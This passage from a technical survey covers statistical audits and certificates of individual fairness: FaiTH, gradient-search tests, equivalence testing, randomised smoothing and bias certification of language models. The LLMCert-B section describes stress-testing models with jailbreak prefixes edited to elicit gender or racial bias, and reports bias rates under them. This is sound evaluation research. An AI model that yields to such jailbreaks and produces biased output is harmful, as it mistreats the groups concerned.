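$$\psi(f) = \max_{\Pi\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}(\ell_j-\ell_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\Pi_{ij}=f_i \ \text{ and }\ \sum_{i,j}c_{ij}\Pi_{ij}\le\epsilon.$$

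It also forbids any move that changes the true label. The objective and constraints are linear in $\Pi$, so standard software finds the exact maximum, and the auditor needs only the model's outputs. The audit value is $\psi$ for the true population, which is the same gap between worst-case and ordinary loss that SenSR's certificate bounds. FaiTH estimates this gap for a single finished model on fresh data, so it doesn't need the large constants that come from covering every model a developer might have trained.

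In the loan model, suppose again that applicants repay exactly when $x_2 \ge 0.5$, and allow only $x_1$ to change. Let the loss be 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Model A is wrong about 10% of applicants, and the program can raise this to 40%, so its audit value is 0.30. Model B's error rate can rise from 0.5% to 2%, so its audit value is 0.015.

The loan model's features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are continuous, so the auditor would have to round them before running FaiTH. If the auditor rounded $x_2$ to 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, no value would lie between 0.49 and 0.51, where Model B's decisions depend on $x_1$, so Model B's measured unfairness would be zero.

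### Why the ordinary bootstrap can fail

The auditor also needs to know how much $\psi$ varies from sample to sample. The usual tool is the bootstrap, which draws $n$ people with replacement from the sample of $n$, recomputes $\psi$, and repeats this many times. The spread of the recomputed values estimates the sampling error.

The bootstrap works if the statistic changes smoothly with the shares $f$, but the maximum of a linear program can have kinks, where the best way of moving people switches abruptly. A simpler example of a statistic with a kink is the smaller of two groups' shares. If each group makes up exactly half the population, the smaller share in a sample can never exceed the true value of 0.5, so the estimate is never too high. But if a sample of 1,000 splits 520 to 480, the smaller share in a bootstrap sample exceeds 0.48 almost half the time. The bootstrap therefore suggests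 that the estimate is too high about as often as it is too low. A larger sample doesn't help, because the sample's distance from the kink and the spread of the bootstrap shrink at the same rate.

Xue and colleagues replace the ordinary bootstrap with one that draws only $m$ people, where $m$ grows much more slowly than $n$. Their rule of thumb is $m = 2\sqrt n$, or 63 people out of 1,000. Smaller draws vary more, so the sample's distance from the kink matters less. In the example, the share of bootstrap values above 0.48 falls to about a fifth, and it tends to zero as $n$ grows. A second replacement, the numerical bootstrap, adds random noise of size about $n^{-1/4}$ to the shares for the same reason.

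Either method gives a lower confidence bound for the audit value, and the auditor rejects the model if this bound is above the tolerance. The probability of rejecting a model whose audit value is within the tolerance is then at most 5% in the limit of large samples.

### The COMPAS audit

Xue and colleagues applied FaiTH to models that predict reoffending from the COMPAS data. They trained on 70% of the data, audited on the other 30%, and repeated the experiment 50 times. They set the distance between two defendants to zero if the two differed only in race or gender, and to infinity otherwise.

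With this metric and a loss that counts errors, the linear program's audit value is simply the share of people whom the model classifies correctly but would misclassify if their race or gender were different. This is a proportion with no kinks, so the ordinary bootstrap would also have worked here.

The tolerance was 0.0365, the midpoint of published estimates of the share of US prisoners who are innocent. The idea is that a prediction tool should not get worse by more than the justice system's existing error rate, though one could argue that existing errors don't justify adding as many again. The table shows averages over the 50 repetitions.

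| Model | Audit value | Lower 95% limit | Accuracy | Statistical parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | .06 | .05 | .67 | .26 |
| Adversarial debiasing | .18 | .16 | .65 | .08 |
| Reweighting | .15 | .14 | .66 | .06 |
| Learned fair representation | .07 | .06 | .66 | .13 |
| Penalised logistic regression | .02 | .01 | .66 | .22 |

The test rejected every model except the last, a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero. To choose the strength of the penalty, Xue and colleagues discarded every setting that failed FaiTH on separate validation data and took the most accurate of the rest. In the run they describe in detail, the chosen model ignored gender but still used race. On average, changing race or gender would have turned a correct prediction into a wrong one for about 2% of people, and the model passed because this is within the tolerance.

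The optimal plan $\Pi$ also shows where a model goes wrong. For the ordinary logistic regression, it moved 31 Black men and 19 white men over 45, all correctly classified as reoffenders, to the profiles of women, for which the model made the wrong prediction. The plan left people aged 25 to 45 and people with one to three prior crimes where they were, because the model treated them the same regardless of race or gender. An auditor could share such findings with the developer without sharing the audit data.

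### Following the gradient to a worse-treated neighbour

Rounding every feature is impractical for data with many continuous features. Maity and colleagues remove the restriction to finite spaces by giving up the exact maximum. They start at a real person $x_0$ and move continuously in the direction that raises the loss fastest, minus a penalty for distance:

$$\dot X(t) = \nabla_x\big\{\ell(f(X(t)),y_0) - \lambda\, d_x^2(X(t),x_0)\big\},\qquad X(0)=x_0.$$

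The path stops at a fixed time $T$ and ends at $\Phi(x_0,y_0)$. The map $\Phi$ is a version of the unfair map that SenSR uses in training. In practice, the auditor follows the path in small steps; the experiment on the Adult data used 500.

For each person, the auditor divides the loss at the end point by the original loss. A ratio of 1 means that the search found no worse treatment. The test statistic is

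$$T_n = S_n - \frac{1.645}{\sqrt n}\,V_n,$$

where $S_n$ is the average ratio in the sample and $V_n$ its standard deviation. $T_n$ is an approximate 95% lower limit for the average ratio in the population, which is the audit value of this test. The auditor rejects the model if $T_n$ exceeds 1.25.

The number 1.25 comes from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule. Under this rule, the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least four fifths of the highest group's rate. Maity and colleagues invert the fraction and allow a loss to grow to at most 1.25 times its original value. This is an analogy, because the rule compares selection rates between groups, not losses between similar people. The limit applies only to the average ratio of new to original loss. If 1% of people had a ratio of 26 and everyone else a ratio of 1, the average would be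 exactly 1.25.

Fixing the length of the search in advance means that two auditors who use the same settings test the same claim, even if the search stops short of the worst point, because the null hypothesis refers to whatever that search finds. However, stopping short raises the Type II error rate. In the Adult experiment, SenSR passed at every search length, but the unfair models failed only when the search was long enough. The search also needs the model's gradients, so it suits a company's own auditors better than outsiders.

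### How the tests judge the loan model

The choice of loss matters as much as the choice of search. Maity and colleagues also offer a version that compares error rates instead of losses. It divides the error rate after the search by the error rate before it, again with a limit of 1.25. The table gives the population value of each measure for the loan model, with free movement along $x_1$ and none along $x_2$.

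| Lending rule | Flip rate | Rise in error rate (limit 0.0365) | Average loss ratio (limit 1.25) | Error-rate ratio (limit 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 2% | 0.015 | 1.02 | 4 |
| Model A | 40% | 0.30 | 1.39 | 4 |
| Model A, scores divided by ten | 40% | 0.30 | 1.03 | 4 |

The loss ratio separates A from B, but the limit of 1.25 is loose. A lender with $t = 0.27$ would pass, although changing $x_1$ could flip its decision for 27% of applicants. Dividing Model A's scores by ten also brings it under the limit without changing any decisions, because the loss can grow only a little when the model's confidence is low for every applicant. Shah demonstrated the same loophole for tolerances on scores.

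The error-rate version closes the loophole but has the opposite weakness, because a test based on the ratio of error rates is harder for very accurate models to pass than for inaccurate ones. All errors in this example come from $x_1$, and the search multiplies them by four whatever the size of $t$. Model B therefore fails, although it is wrong about only 0.5% of applicants before the search.

### The Adult audit

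Maity and colleagues audited four models on the Adult data, using ten random train-test splits and the metric described earlier, which also discounts features correlated with race and gender. "Projection" means deleting the sensitive directions before ordinary training. "Reductions" is a method that enforces group fairness. The gender gap in the table is the average odds difference, which is the mean of the gaps between women and men in true and false positive rates.

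| Model | $T_n$ | Rejected (of 10) | Balanced accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.676 | 10 | 81.7% | −0.151 |
| Projection | 1.660 | 9 | 82.5% | −0.147 |
| Reductions | 5.712 | 10 | 80.0% | 0.001 |
| SenSR | 1.021 | 0 | 76.5% | −0.074 |

SenSR passed every time but lost about five points of balanced accuracy. The passes are less surprising given that the audit's metric came from the same method as SenSR's training metric, applied to different data from the same source. The result shows that SenSR provides the intended fairness on new people, but it isn't evidence that SenSR would pass under another reasonable metric.

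The size of $T_n$ should also be read with caution, because for the ordinary network it had a standard deviation of 2.2 across the ten splits. People whom the model classifies with great confidence have tiny losses, and dividing by a tiny loss gives an enormous ratio. Counting errors instead of measuring loss gave a steadier value of 2.262, with a standard deviation of 0.356. The verdicts were the same except that projection failed eight times instead of nine.

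On COMPAS, projection, which deletes the sensitive directions, did almost as well as SenSR. Projection had a $T_n$ of 1.161 and failed two of ten audits, while SenSR had a $T_n$ of 1.098 and failed none. Both had a balanced accuracy of 64%, compared with 67.5% for the ordinary network. A lender or court that wants to pass this kind of audit may therefore not need robust training on every dataset.

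### The conflict with group fairness

In both papers, methods that made groups more equal could make the treatment of similar people less equal. On COMPAS, reweighting cut the statistical parity gap from .26 to .06 but raised the audit value in Xue and colleagues' test from .06 to .15. The fitted model gave race a large coefficient.

A variant of the loan model shows why this can happen. Suppose ability to repay, $x_2$, is uniform between 0 and 0.8 in one group and between 0.2 and 1 in the other. With a single cut-off at 0.5, the lender ignores group membership but approves 37.5% of the first group and 62.5% of the second. The lender can close this gap by using a cut-off of 0.4 for the first group and 0.6 for the second, which approves half of each. But the decision then depends on group membership for everyone with an $x_2$ between 0.4 and 0.6, a quarter of each group.

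The models in the Adult audit had no access to race or gender, so they could adjust only through correlated features. Reductions removed the gender gap almost completely and had the highest $T_n$. Its difference in $T_n$ from the ordinary network is within the noise, but the version of $T_n$ that counts errors supports the difference, at 3.275 for Reductions and 2.262 for the ordinary network.

Group and individual fairness don't always conflict, though. On COMPAS, Reductions lowered $T_n$ from 2.385 to 1.763, which was still too high to pass. Learned fair representation halved the statistical parity gap and raised the audit value by only .01. SenSR, which aims at individual fairness, also halved the gender gap on Adult. Maity and colleagues conjecture that the conflict arises because group-fairness methods forcibly balance outcomes.

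The conflict also depends on the metric. If the first group is less able to repay because of past discrimination, a regulator might consider an applicant at 0.4 in that group similar to one at 0.6 in the other. Under that metric, the two cut-offs treat similar people alike and the single cut-off doesn't.

### Approximate and exact error rates

The 5% error rate of both tests holds only asymptotically. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) deals with the same problem in group fairness with a standard large-sample test for big subgroups and a Bayesian calculation for small ones.

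A flip rate allows exact limits for any sample size. If a model flips its decision for a share $p$ of people, the probability of seeing no flips among $n$ independently drawn people is $(1-p)^n$. The exact 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$. To show that a flip rate is below 0.1%, an auditor needs about 3,000 people and no flips. If flips occur, the auditor can solve the corresponding binomial equation, and the required sample grows.

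| Flips observed | People needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |

The limit is exact only if the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. An auditor who keeps adding people until the result looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. The draws must also be independent and come from the population the model will serve. Gao and colleagues' 24,024 pairs come from 6,006 job postings, four pairs per posting, so they carry less information than 24,024 independent pairs would. Gao and colleagues account for this by resampling whole postings.

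As in other audits, the limit covers only the flips that the auditor's search for similar people can find.

### Reversing the null hypothesis

FaiTH and the test by Maity and colleagues both start with the null hypothesis that the model is fair and reject it only if the data provide enough evidence against it. A model can therefore easily pass a small or noisy audit. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) points out that, in tests of this form, failing to reject the null hypothesis is not statistical evidence that it is true.

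An auditor who wants such evidence can reverse the hypotheses and presume that the model is unfair until the data show otherwise. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) suggests that external auditors, who want to show that a model is unfair, keep the usual null hypothesis, while a company's own auditors might reverse it. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) uses the reversed form, so a model passes only with affirmative evidence that its disparity is within the regulator's tolerance.

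The earlier loan audit tolerates a flip rate of 5% and rejects a model at ten or more flips among 100 applicants. In the reversed version, the null hypothesis is that the model's flip rate is 5% or more. To keep the probability of passing such a model below 5%, the auditor can allow at most one flip in 100 applicants, or 16 in 500. The table shows how often each model passes.

| True flip rate | Ordinary test, 100 people | Reversed test, 100 people | Reversed test, 500 people |
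|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (Model B) | almost 100% | 40% | 97% |
| 5% | 97% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| 6% | 92% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 40% (Model A) | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

With 100 people, the reversed test fails Model B more than half the time, although B is well within the tolerance. A larger sample fixes this, so a company with a fair model has a reason to collect more data. Under the ordinary test, a company with an unfair model benefits from collecting less data.

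A gap between groups can be positive or negative, so the auditor must rule out large gaps in both directions. The standard method uses two one-sided tests. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) shows that this is the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies within the tolerance. The audit values of FaiTH and of Maity and colleagues can't fall below their ideal values of 0 and 1 respectively, so an upper limit is enough. Xue and colleagues' penalised regression would have met this stricter standard on average, since the upper end of its 95% interval was .02.

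Vohra and Ravikiran sent five language models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. They then asked which effects the data could exclude. When the models ranked job applicants, the data excluded any penalty above 0.052 positions. This rules out the largest penalty reported in an earlier study, 0.067 positions. For lending and triage, the smallest effects they could detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so they could not rule out a penalty of 0.067 in those two areas.

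They also planted artificial disparities in the data to check that their method could find them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. The method still measures average differences between groups, so it would miss flips that cancel each other out.

The search in the earlier tests can miss the worst-treated neighbour, and reversing the null hypothesis makes this weakness more serious. In an ordinary test, a miss only reduces the chance of catching an unfair model. A reversed test can pass an unfair model far more often than its stated error rate, because the upper limit covers only the unfairness that the search found.

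The other weakness is the large-sample approximation. Suppose 1% of people have a loss ratio of 31 and everyone else has a ratio of 1. The average is 1.30, so the model is over the limit. But 37% of samples of 100 people include none of the mistreated people. Every ratio in such a sample is 1, so the estimated variation is zero and the upper limit is also 1. The reversed test would pass this model 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. No formula can fix this completely, because the loss ratio has no ceiling, so a group too rare to appear in the sample could raise the average by any amount. Flip rates avoid the problem because they can't exceed 100%.

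A reversed test also needs a tolerance above zero, because no sample can show that a model never flips.

### How many questions an audit needs

The cost of an audit depends mainly on how close the model is to the tolerance. Singh and colleagues give a formula for gaps between two groups:

$$n = \left(\frac{(Z_{1-\alpha/2}+Z_{1-\beta})(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)}{\tau-U_{\text{tol}}}\right)^2.$$

Here $\tau$ is the true gap, $U_{\text{tol}}$ is the tolerated gap, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ measure the variation within each group. The two $Z$ values are quantiles of the normal distribution, set by the Type I error rate $\alpha$ and the Type II error rate $\beta$. If the difference between $\tau$ and $U_{\text{tol}}$ is halved, the required sample size quadruples.

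The same reasoning applies to a flip rate. If the tolerance is 5%, an ordinary one-sided test needs about 150 applicants to have an 80% chance of catching a violation when the true rate is 10%, but about 3,100 when it is 6%.

Estimating a rate to within $\epsilon$ by random sampling takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ questions. Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, aim to use fewer questions for individual fairness by choosing which ones to ask. Their method writes the model as a sum of simple patterns, each involving a subset of the features. It searches for the patterns with the largest weights and computes the flip rate from them. Their main result is that about $1/\epsilon$ questions are enough. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, that would mean hundreds instead of tens of thousands, depending on the constants.

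The full bound also depends on the number of important patterns, so the saving isn't guaranteed for every model. If a separate coin toss decided whether each applicant's decision flips, no choice of questions could beat random sampling. The method should help most with models that depend on a few simple combinations of features.

The experiment doesn't show that the new method is better than a properly run random sample. With 1,000 queries to a logistic regression on COMPAS, the new method's average error was between 0.029 and 0.092, depending on how much the features changed, while random sampling had errors of up to 0.309. But an unbiased estimate of a rate from 1,000 independent draws has a standard error of at most 0.016, so the random sampling baseline must have been estimating a different quantity, perhaps because it drew people from the whole input space and not from the data.

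Ajarra and colleagues also compare each person with a random neighbour instead of the worst-case one. In the loan model, replacing $x_1$ with a random new value flips Model A's decision for 13% of applicants, while the worst-case value flips it for 40%, so an auditor who uses this measure would need a stricter tolerance.

More recent work on how many queries an audit needs mostly concerns group fairness. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) selects questions that reveal differences in a language model's accuracy between groups with as few queries as possible. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that an auditor needs more queries as the possible differences between groups become more complex, even if the auditor chooses every query. *Testing Fairness with Utility Trade-offs* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) builds a test from the same mathematics of moving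 populations as FaiTH, but tests for a form of demographic parity.

A company may also change its model after the audit. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) describes an auditor who has asked the model about a random half of the people in one group. If the model is flexible enough, the company can later change its answers for the other half. This can shift the measured gap between groups by up to 50 percentage points, although every recorded answer still matches the model. A flip audit has the same weakness, because a changed model can agree with the old one on all the audited pairs and treat everyone else differently. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) studies how many samples an auditor needs to account for such changes when the target is statistical parity.

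## Certificates computed by random sampling

Randomised smoothing uses random sampling to support a guarantee about one person and everyone similar to them, whereas an audit samples people at random to learn about a population. Smoothing works for models far too large for bound propagation, but it certifies an altered version of the model, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

### Why averaging over noise limits change

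Suppose a model $f$ approves or rejects each applicant. Randomised smoothing adds random noise $t$ to an applicant's features many times and records how often $f$ approves. The output of the smoothed model is

$$h(x) = P\big(f(x+t) = \text{approve}\big).$$

Moving from $x$ to a nearby $x'$ slightly shifts the cloud of noisy inputs. The two clouds mostly overlap, and $f$ gives the same answer at any point in the overlap, whichever applicant the point came from. The approval probability can therefore change only by the share of the cloud that doesn't overlap. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, this gives

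$$|h(x)-h(x')| \le \frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the smoothed model's outputs for two applicants at distance 0.1 differ by at most four percentage points. The bound holds for any $f$, so certification doesn't require access to the model's internals.

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues derived a related guarantee for decisions in 2019. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the smoothed model's most likely decision and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The most likely decision is then the same for everyone within the radius

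$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With only two possible decisions, this simplifies to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

Both inequalities are proved, but the probabilities in them are unknown, so the developer has to estimate them by running $f$ on a sample of noisy inputs. As *Position* (2025) explains, the radius formula therefore uses a lower confidence limit for $p_A$ and an upper one for $p_B$. The certificate can be wrong only if the true $p_A$ is below its limit or the true $p_B$ is above its limit, and the developer chooses how often that may happen.

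In the loan model, we add noise with $\sigma = 1$ to $x_1$ only and consider an applicant at $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 0.6$. Model A approves about 69% of the noisy copies, which gives a radius of 0.5. Since $x_1$ can move by 1, the applicant gets no certificate. This is correct, because Model A rejects applicants at $x_2 = 0.6$ whose $x_1$ is below −0.5. Model B approves nearly every copy. If it approves all of 100,000 copies, the lower limit for $p_A$ at 99.9% confidence is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8, which is large enough to certify the applicant.

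The radius can't exceed 3.8$\sigma$ with this sample size, however fair the model is. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed model, so the lender would have to decide each application by a vote among the model's predictions on noisy copies of the applicant's data.

### Smoothing a model to fit a metric

Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, use smoothing to enforce the Lipschitz condition of Dwork and colleagues for every possible pair of people. For a metric that gives feature $i$ the weight $w_i$,

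$$D(x,x') = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i (x_i-x'_i)^2},$$

they add Gaussian noise with variance $1/(2\pi w_i)$ to each feature. They prove that the approval probabilities of any two people then differ by at most $D(x,x')$. This is a global guarantee, and it holds for any yes-or-no classifier.

Smoothing adds more noise to features that are supposed to matter less. Suppose the metric in the loan model gives $x_1$ a weight of 0.01 and $x_2$ a weight of 1. The noise then has standard deviations of 4.0 and 0.40, respectively. Applicants at the two extremes of $x_1$ are 0.2 apart, so their approval probabilities can differ by at most 0.2. The largest difference after smoothing Model A is 0.18, so the bound is fairly tight.

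But the noise in $x_1$ also weakens the effect of ability to repay on approval. At $x_1 = 0$, the approval probability rises only from 0.29 for the least able applicant to 0.71 for the most able. Reducing the weight on $x_1$ to zero would require infinite noise, and Model A would then approve every applicant with probability one half, so a lender who wants to ignore $x_1$ completely should delete it instead.

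Smoothing doesn't make the final decisions fairer in this example. If the lender approves everyone whose probability is at least one half, the decisions are the same as the original Model A's, and changing $x_1$ still flips 40% of them. Yeom and Fredrikson point out that choosing the most likely class is incompatible with their guarantee, so they report both a model's accuracy and the average probability it assigns to the correct class.

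The theorem assumes exact probabilities. With $n$ noisy samples per person and $m$ classes, Yeom and Fredrikson show that the estimated outputs for a given pair differ by at most $D(x,x') + \epsilon$, except with probability at most

$$2m\,e^{-4n\epsilon^2/m^2}.$$

For two classes, $n = 100{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound on the failure probability is 0.018%. This bound applies to each pair of people separately. A thousand people form almost 500,000 pairs, so it allows about 90 failures among them. About 175,000 samples per person would be enough to cover all these pairs at once with 95% confidence, but the same argument can't cover infinitely many possible people.

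Yeom and Fredrikson also suggest a way to choose the weights. Instead of starting with a metric, they look for the smallest one under which an existing model is fair, and then ask whether that metric is acceptable. For a linear score, the smallest weighted metric adds up the differences in each feature, multiplied by the size of that feature's coefficient. For Model A it is

$$0.4\,|x_1-x'_1| + 2\,|x_2-x'_2|.$$

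A regulator can see from this that in Model A, the full range of $x_1$ is equivalent to a difference of 0.4 in ability to repay, compared with 0.02 in Model B.

The experiments took the relative weights from a logistic regression, scaled them to average 1, and smoothed a neural network to fit the resulting metric. The four datasets were Adult, COMPAS, a Chicago police list of people at risk of involvement in shootings, and brain recordings of epileptic seizures. With Gaussian noise, the smoothed networks were roughly as accurate as the logistic regression or more accurate. The largest gain was on the seizure data, where the logistic regression was 82.2% accurate, the original network was 96.6% accurate, and two of the three Gaussian-smoothed versions came within 0.2 points of the original network.

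This shows that smoothing can preserve accuracy, but the fairness guarantee was weak. The weights reflect how much each feature helps prediction, so a predictive sensitive attribute gets a large weight. If the logistic regression had learned Model A's coefficients, the scaled weights would be 1/3 for $x_1$ and 5/3 for $x_2$. Under the metric that adds up weighted differences, the approval probabilities of two applicants who differ only in $x_1$ could then differ by 67 percentage points.

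### Similar faces

Photographs need a different notion of similarity, because two pictures of the same face in different skin tones differ in thousands of pixels. Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, define similarity with Glow, a generative model that converts each image into a list of numbers and can convert any such list back into an image. To find the direction for pale skin, they average the lists for faces labelled as pale, do the same for the other faces, and subtract. If $z$ is a person's list and $a$ this direction, the similar faces are

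$$\{\,z + t\,a : |t| \le 1\,\}.$$

Their method, LASSI, keeps LCIFR's division between a data producer and a data consumer but replaces the mixed-integer program with sampling:

1. The producer trains an encoder to give similar faces similar representations, comparing each face with ten random points on its line.
2. The producer smooths the encoder with 10,000 noisy samples and computes a ball that contains the representations of everyone on the line, with 99% confidence.
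3. The consumer smooths the classifier with 100,000 noisy samples and computes a radius within which its decision can't change, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the consumer's radius is larger than the producer's, the person gets a certificate.

The two failure probabilities add up to at most 1.1%. Sampling took up to six seconds per image, so the researchers tested only 312 images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and 343 from FairFace, which balances its photographs by race. The table gives the share of people certified and then the accuracy, both as percentages. "Augmented" means ordinary training with extra images of similar faces.

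| Prediction and sensitive attribute | Ordinary | Augmented | LASSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, pale skin | 0.6 / 86.3 | 12.2 / 85.7 | 98.0 / 85.9 |
| Smiling, youth | 38.2 / 86.3 | 43.0 / 85.9 | 98.8 / 86.3 |
| Smiling, pale skin, youth and blond hair | 0.0 / 86.2 | 3.6 / 86.4 | 86.5 / 85.5 |
| Earrings, pale skin | 24.3 / 81.3 | 40.4 / 81.0 | 98.5 / 85.0 |
| Over or under 30, race (FairFace) | 5.7 / 69.0 | 4.8 / 68.9 | 95.0 / 72.0 |
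| Nine age groups, race (FairFace) | 0.0 / 42.2 | 0.0 / 39.9 | 65.9 / 41.5 |

The loss in accuracy looks negligible partly because all three models in the table use Glow and smoothing. A standard image classifier reached 90.9% on smiling and 88.2% on earrings, so the full loss on those tasks is three to five percentage points.

The increase in certified rates also overstates how much the treatment of people changed. For smiling and pale skin, the ordinary model gave the faces at both ends of the line the same decision as the original for 78.4% of people, but it was certified for only 0.6%. LASSI improved equal treatment from 78.4% to 99.6%, but most of the gain in certificates came from making equal treatment easier to prove.

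Peychev and colleagues used the same check to look for false certificates. Across 150 combinations of model, task and random seed, they found eight certified people whose decision changed at one end of the line. This is well within the permitted 1.1%, though the check covers only two points on each line.

### How far the generative model can be trusted

The certificate covers the faces that Glow produces along the chosen direction, which may differ from the faces a person would consider similar. Pale skin may be correlated with other features in the photographs, in which case a direction computed as a simple difference of averages would change those features too. When Peychev and colleagues used the direction that best separates pale faces from the rest, the ordinary model's certified rate rose from 0.6% to 34.0%. Another published method for finding the direction gave 89.0%. Changing the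 direction could therefore raise the ordinary model's certified rate almost as much as fair training did. LASSI's rate hardly changed and was 98.8% with the direction that best separates the faces.

Nobody can check the similar faces directly, because CelebA has no photographs of the same person with different skin tones. The researchers therefore used computer-drawn shapes, for which they could produce every true variant. They trained models to recognise an object's colour from data in which colour was correlated with orientation, then tested 300 objects in 15 orientations each. LASSI certified 81.3% of the objects. Only one object received different answers in different orientations, and none of its variants had a certificate.

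In this case, the certificates for Glow's images therefore also held for the true ones. Faces are harder because Glow may fail to generate some similar people or may reproduce biases in its training photographs. Peychev and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend that people inspect the generated images.

### A confidence interval for language models

Language models are too large for the exact verifiers, which also need access to weights that many companies keep secret. Smoothing doesn't need the weights, but *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that each certificate usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) adds that the certificate would apply to a smoothed language model that is far too slow to use.

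Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, therefore drop the requirement that a model be fair on every input. They expect that some prompt will always elicit a biased response, so they estimate how often this happens. Their method, LLMCert-B, starts with a small set of prompts that differ only in a group term, such as a request to complete a sentence about a man's or a woman's profession. It then repeats the following steps 50 times:

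1. Draw a random prefix and put it in front of every prompt in the set.
2. Send each prompt to the language model separately.
3. Let a bias detector, another program, compare the responses.

The certificate is an exact 95% binomial interval for the probability that a set of responses is unbiased. The researchers used three kinds of prefix: 100 random word fragments, mixtures of jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safety training), and a jailbreak with noise added to its internal representation. They had edited the main jailbreak to ask explicitly for gender or racial bias.

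The tests covered nine models from 2023 and 2024, using 48 racial stereotypes and 250 sentences about professions, which compare men and women. The table shows five of the models. Each range gives the average lower and upper limits over all sentences, in per cent.

| Model | Professions, no prefix | Professions, random prefix | Professions, jailbreak mixture | Stereotypes, jailbreak mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
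| Mistral-7B | 100.0 | 92–100 | 22–42 | 85–99 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5 | 92–100 | 44–67 | 66–88 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2 | 92–100 | 60–83 | 73–93 |
| GPT-4 | 99.8 | 92–100 | 80–96 | 93–100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6 | 93–100 | 92–100 | 93–100 |

Jailbreaks revealed large differences between models that looked equally unbiased on plain prompts. But these results describe models under attack, so they can't be used to infer how often an ordinary user would see bias. They also don't describe the worst possible attack, because the interval is for an average over random prefixes.

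With 50 samples, the best possible result is a range of 93–100%, so a bias rate of 7% remains possible even if the detector flags nothing. Raising the lower bound to 99% would take about 370 samples with no biased sets.

The interval also accounts only for sampling error, not for the detector's mistakes. In a comparison with human annotators on the profession sentences, 93% of the cases the detector flagged were biased, but it found only half of the biased cases. If those rates held for GPT-4 under the jailbreak mixture, a flagged rate of 4% to 20% would correspond to a true rate of about 7% to 37%. Chaudhary and colleagues also conclude that the bias is worse than their bounds suggest.

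The stereotype detector flags a model only if it agrees with a stereotype about one group but not another, so a model that agrees with the stereotype about both groups counts as unbiased. Refusing to answer also counts as unbiased, which improved the results of GPT-4 on stereotypes and of Claude and Llama more generally.

### The same quantity in paired audits

The résumé audit by Gao and colleagues measures the share of matched inputs that a model treats differently, which is almost the same thing that LLMCert-B measures. On LLMCert-B's scale, the models released since 2024 treated between 84.8% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 97.7% (Gemma-4-31B) of pairs equally.

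The audit is more precise than the certificates. Even if the four pairs from each job posting carried no more information than one, the 95% interval for Gemma-4-31B would be about 97.3% to 98.1%. The audit also needs no bias detector, because each response is a yes or a no. Gao and colleagues set the models to always give their most likely answer, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues let the answers vary, so some of the differences in LLMCert-B may come from chance variation between responses.

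LLMCert-B and a statistical audit both sample a finished model and estimate a rate with a stated probability of error, so there is no mathematical reason to call only one of them a certificate. LLMCert-B is an audit by the definitions in the first section. Randomised smoothing also relies on sampling, but a theorem extends its results from samples around one person to a guarantee for infinitely many people who weren't sampled. LLMCert-B has no such theorem, and its interval can't rule out bias on any particular new prompt.

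A practical advantage of LLMCert-B is that a computer program defines its population of prompts, so anyone can draw as many fresh, independent samples as they like. An audit based on job postings has to assume that the postings resemble those the model will be given. LLMCert-B also gives a separate interval for each sentence, which helps a developer find problematic prompts. But at 95% confidence, about 12 of the 250 intervals for professions could fail to contain the true rate.

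Human graders can replace the detector, but they introduce their own errors. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders compared responses to matched questions about patients and judged 26% of them biased, with a 95% interval of 20% to 31%. The graders differed significantly in how often they saw bias, so a different panel might have produced a different rate.

The form of the question matters too. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports that Vohra and Ravikiran found that whether models were asked to rate or rank applicants made about as much difference as the applicants' demographic groups. They registered their planned comparisons in advance, so they could not choose the most striking ones afterwards. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses harmless paraphrases as a baseline. LLMCert-B could include the same control by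 sending two paraphrases about the same group and measuring how often the detector flags them.

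## The same model judged by certificate and by audit

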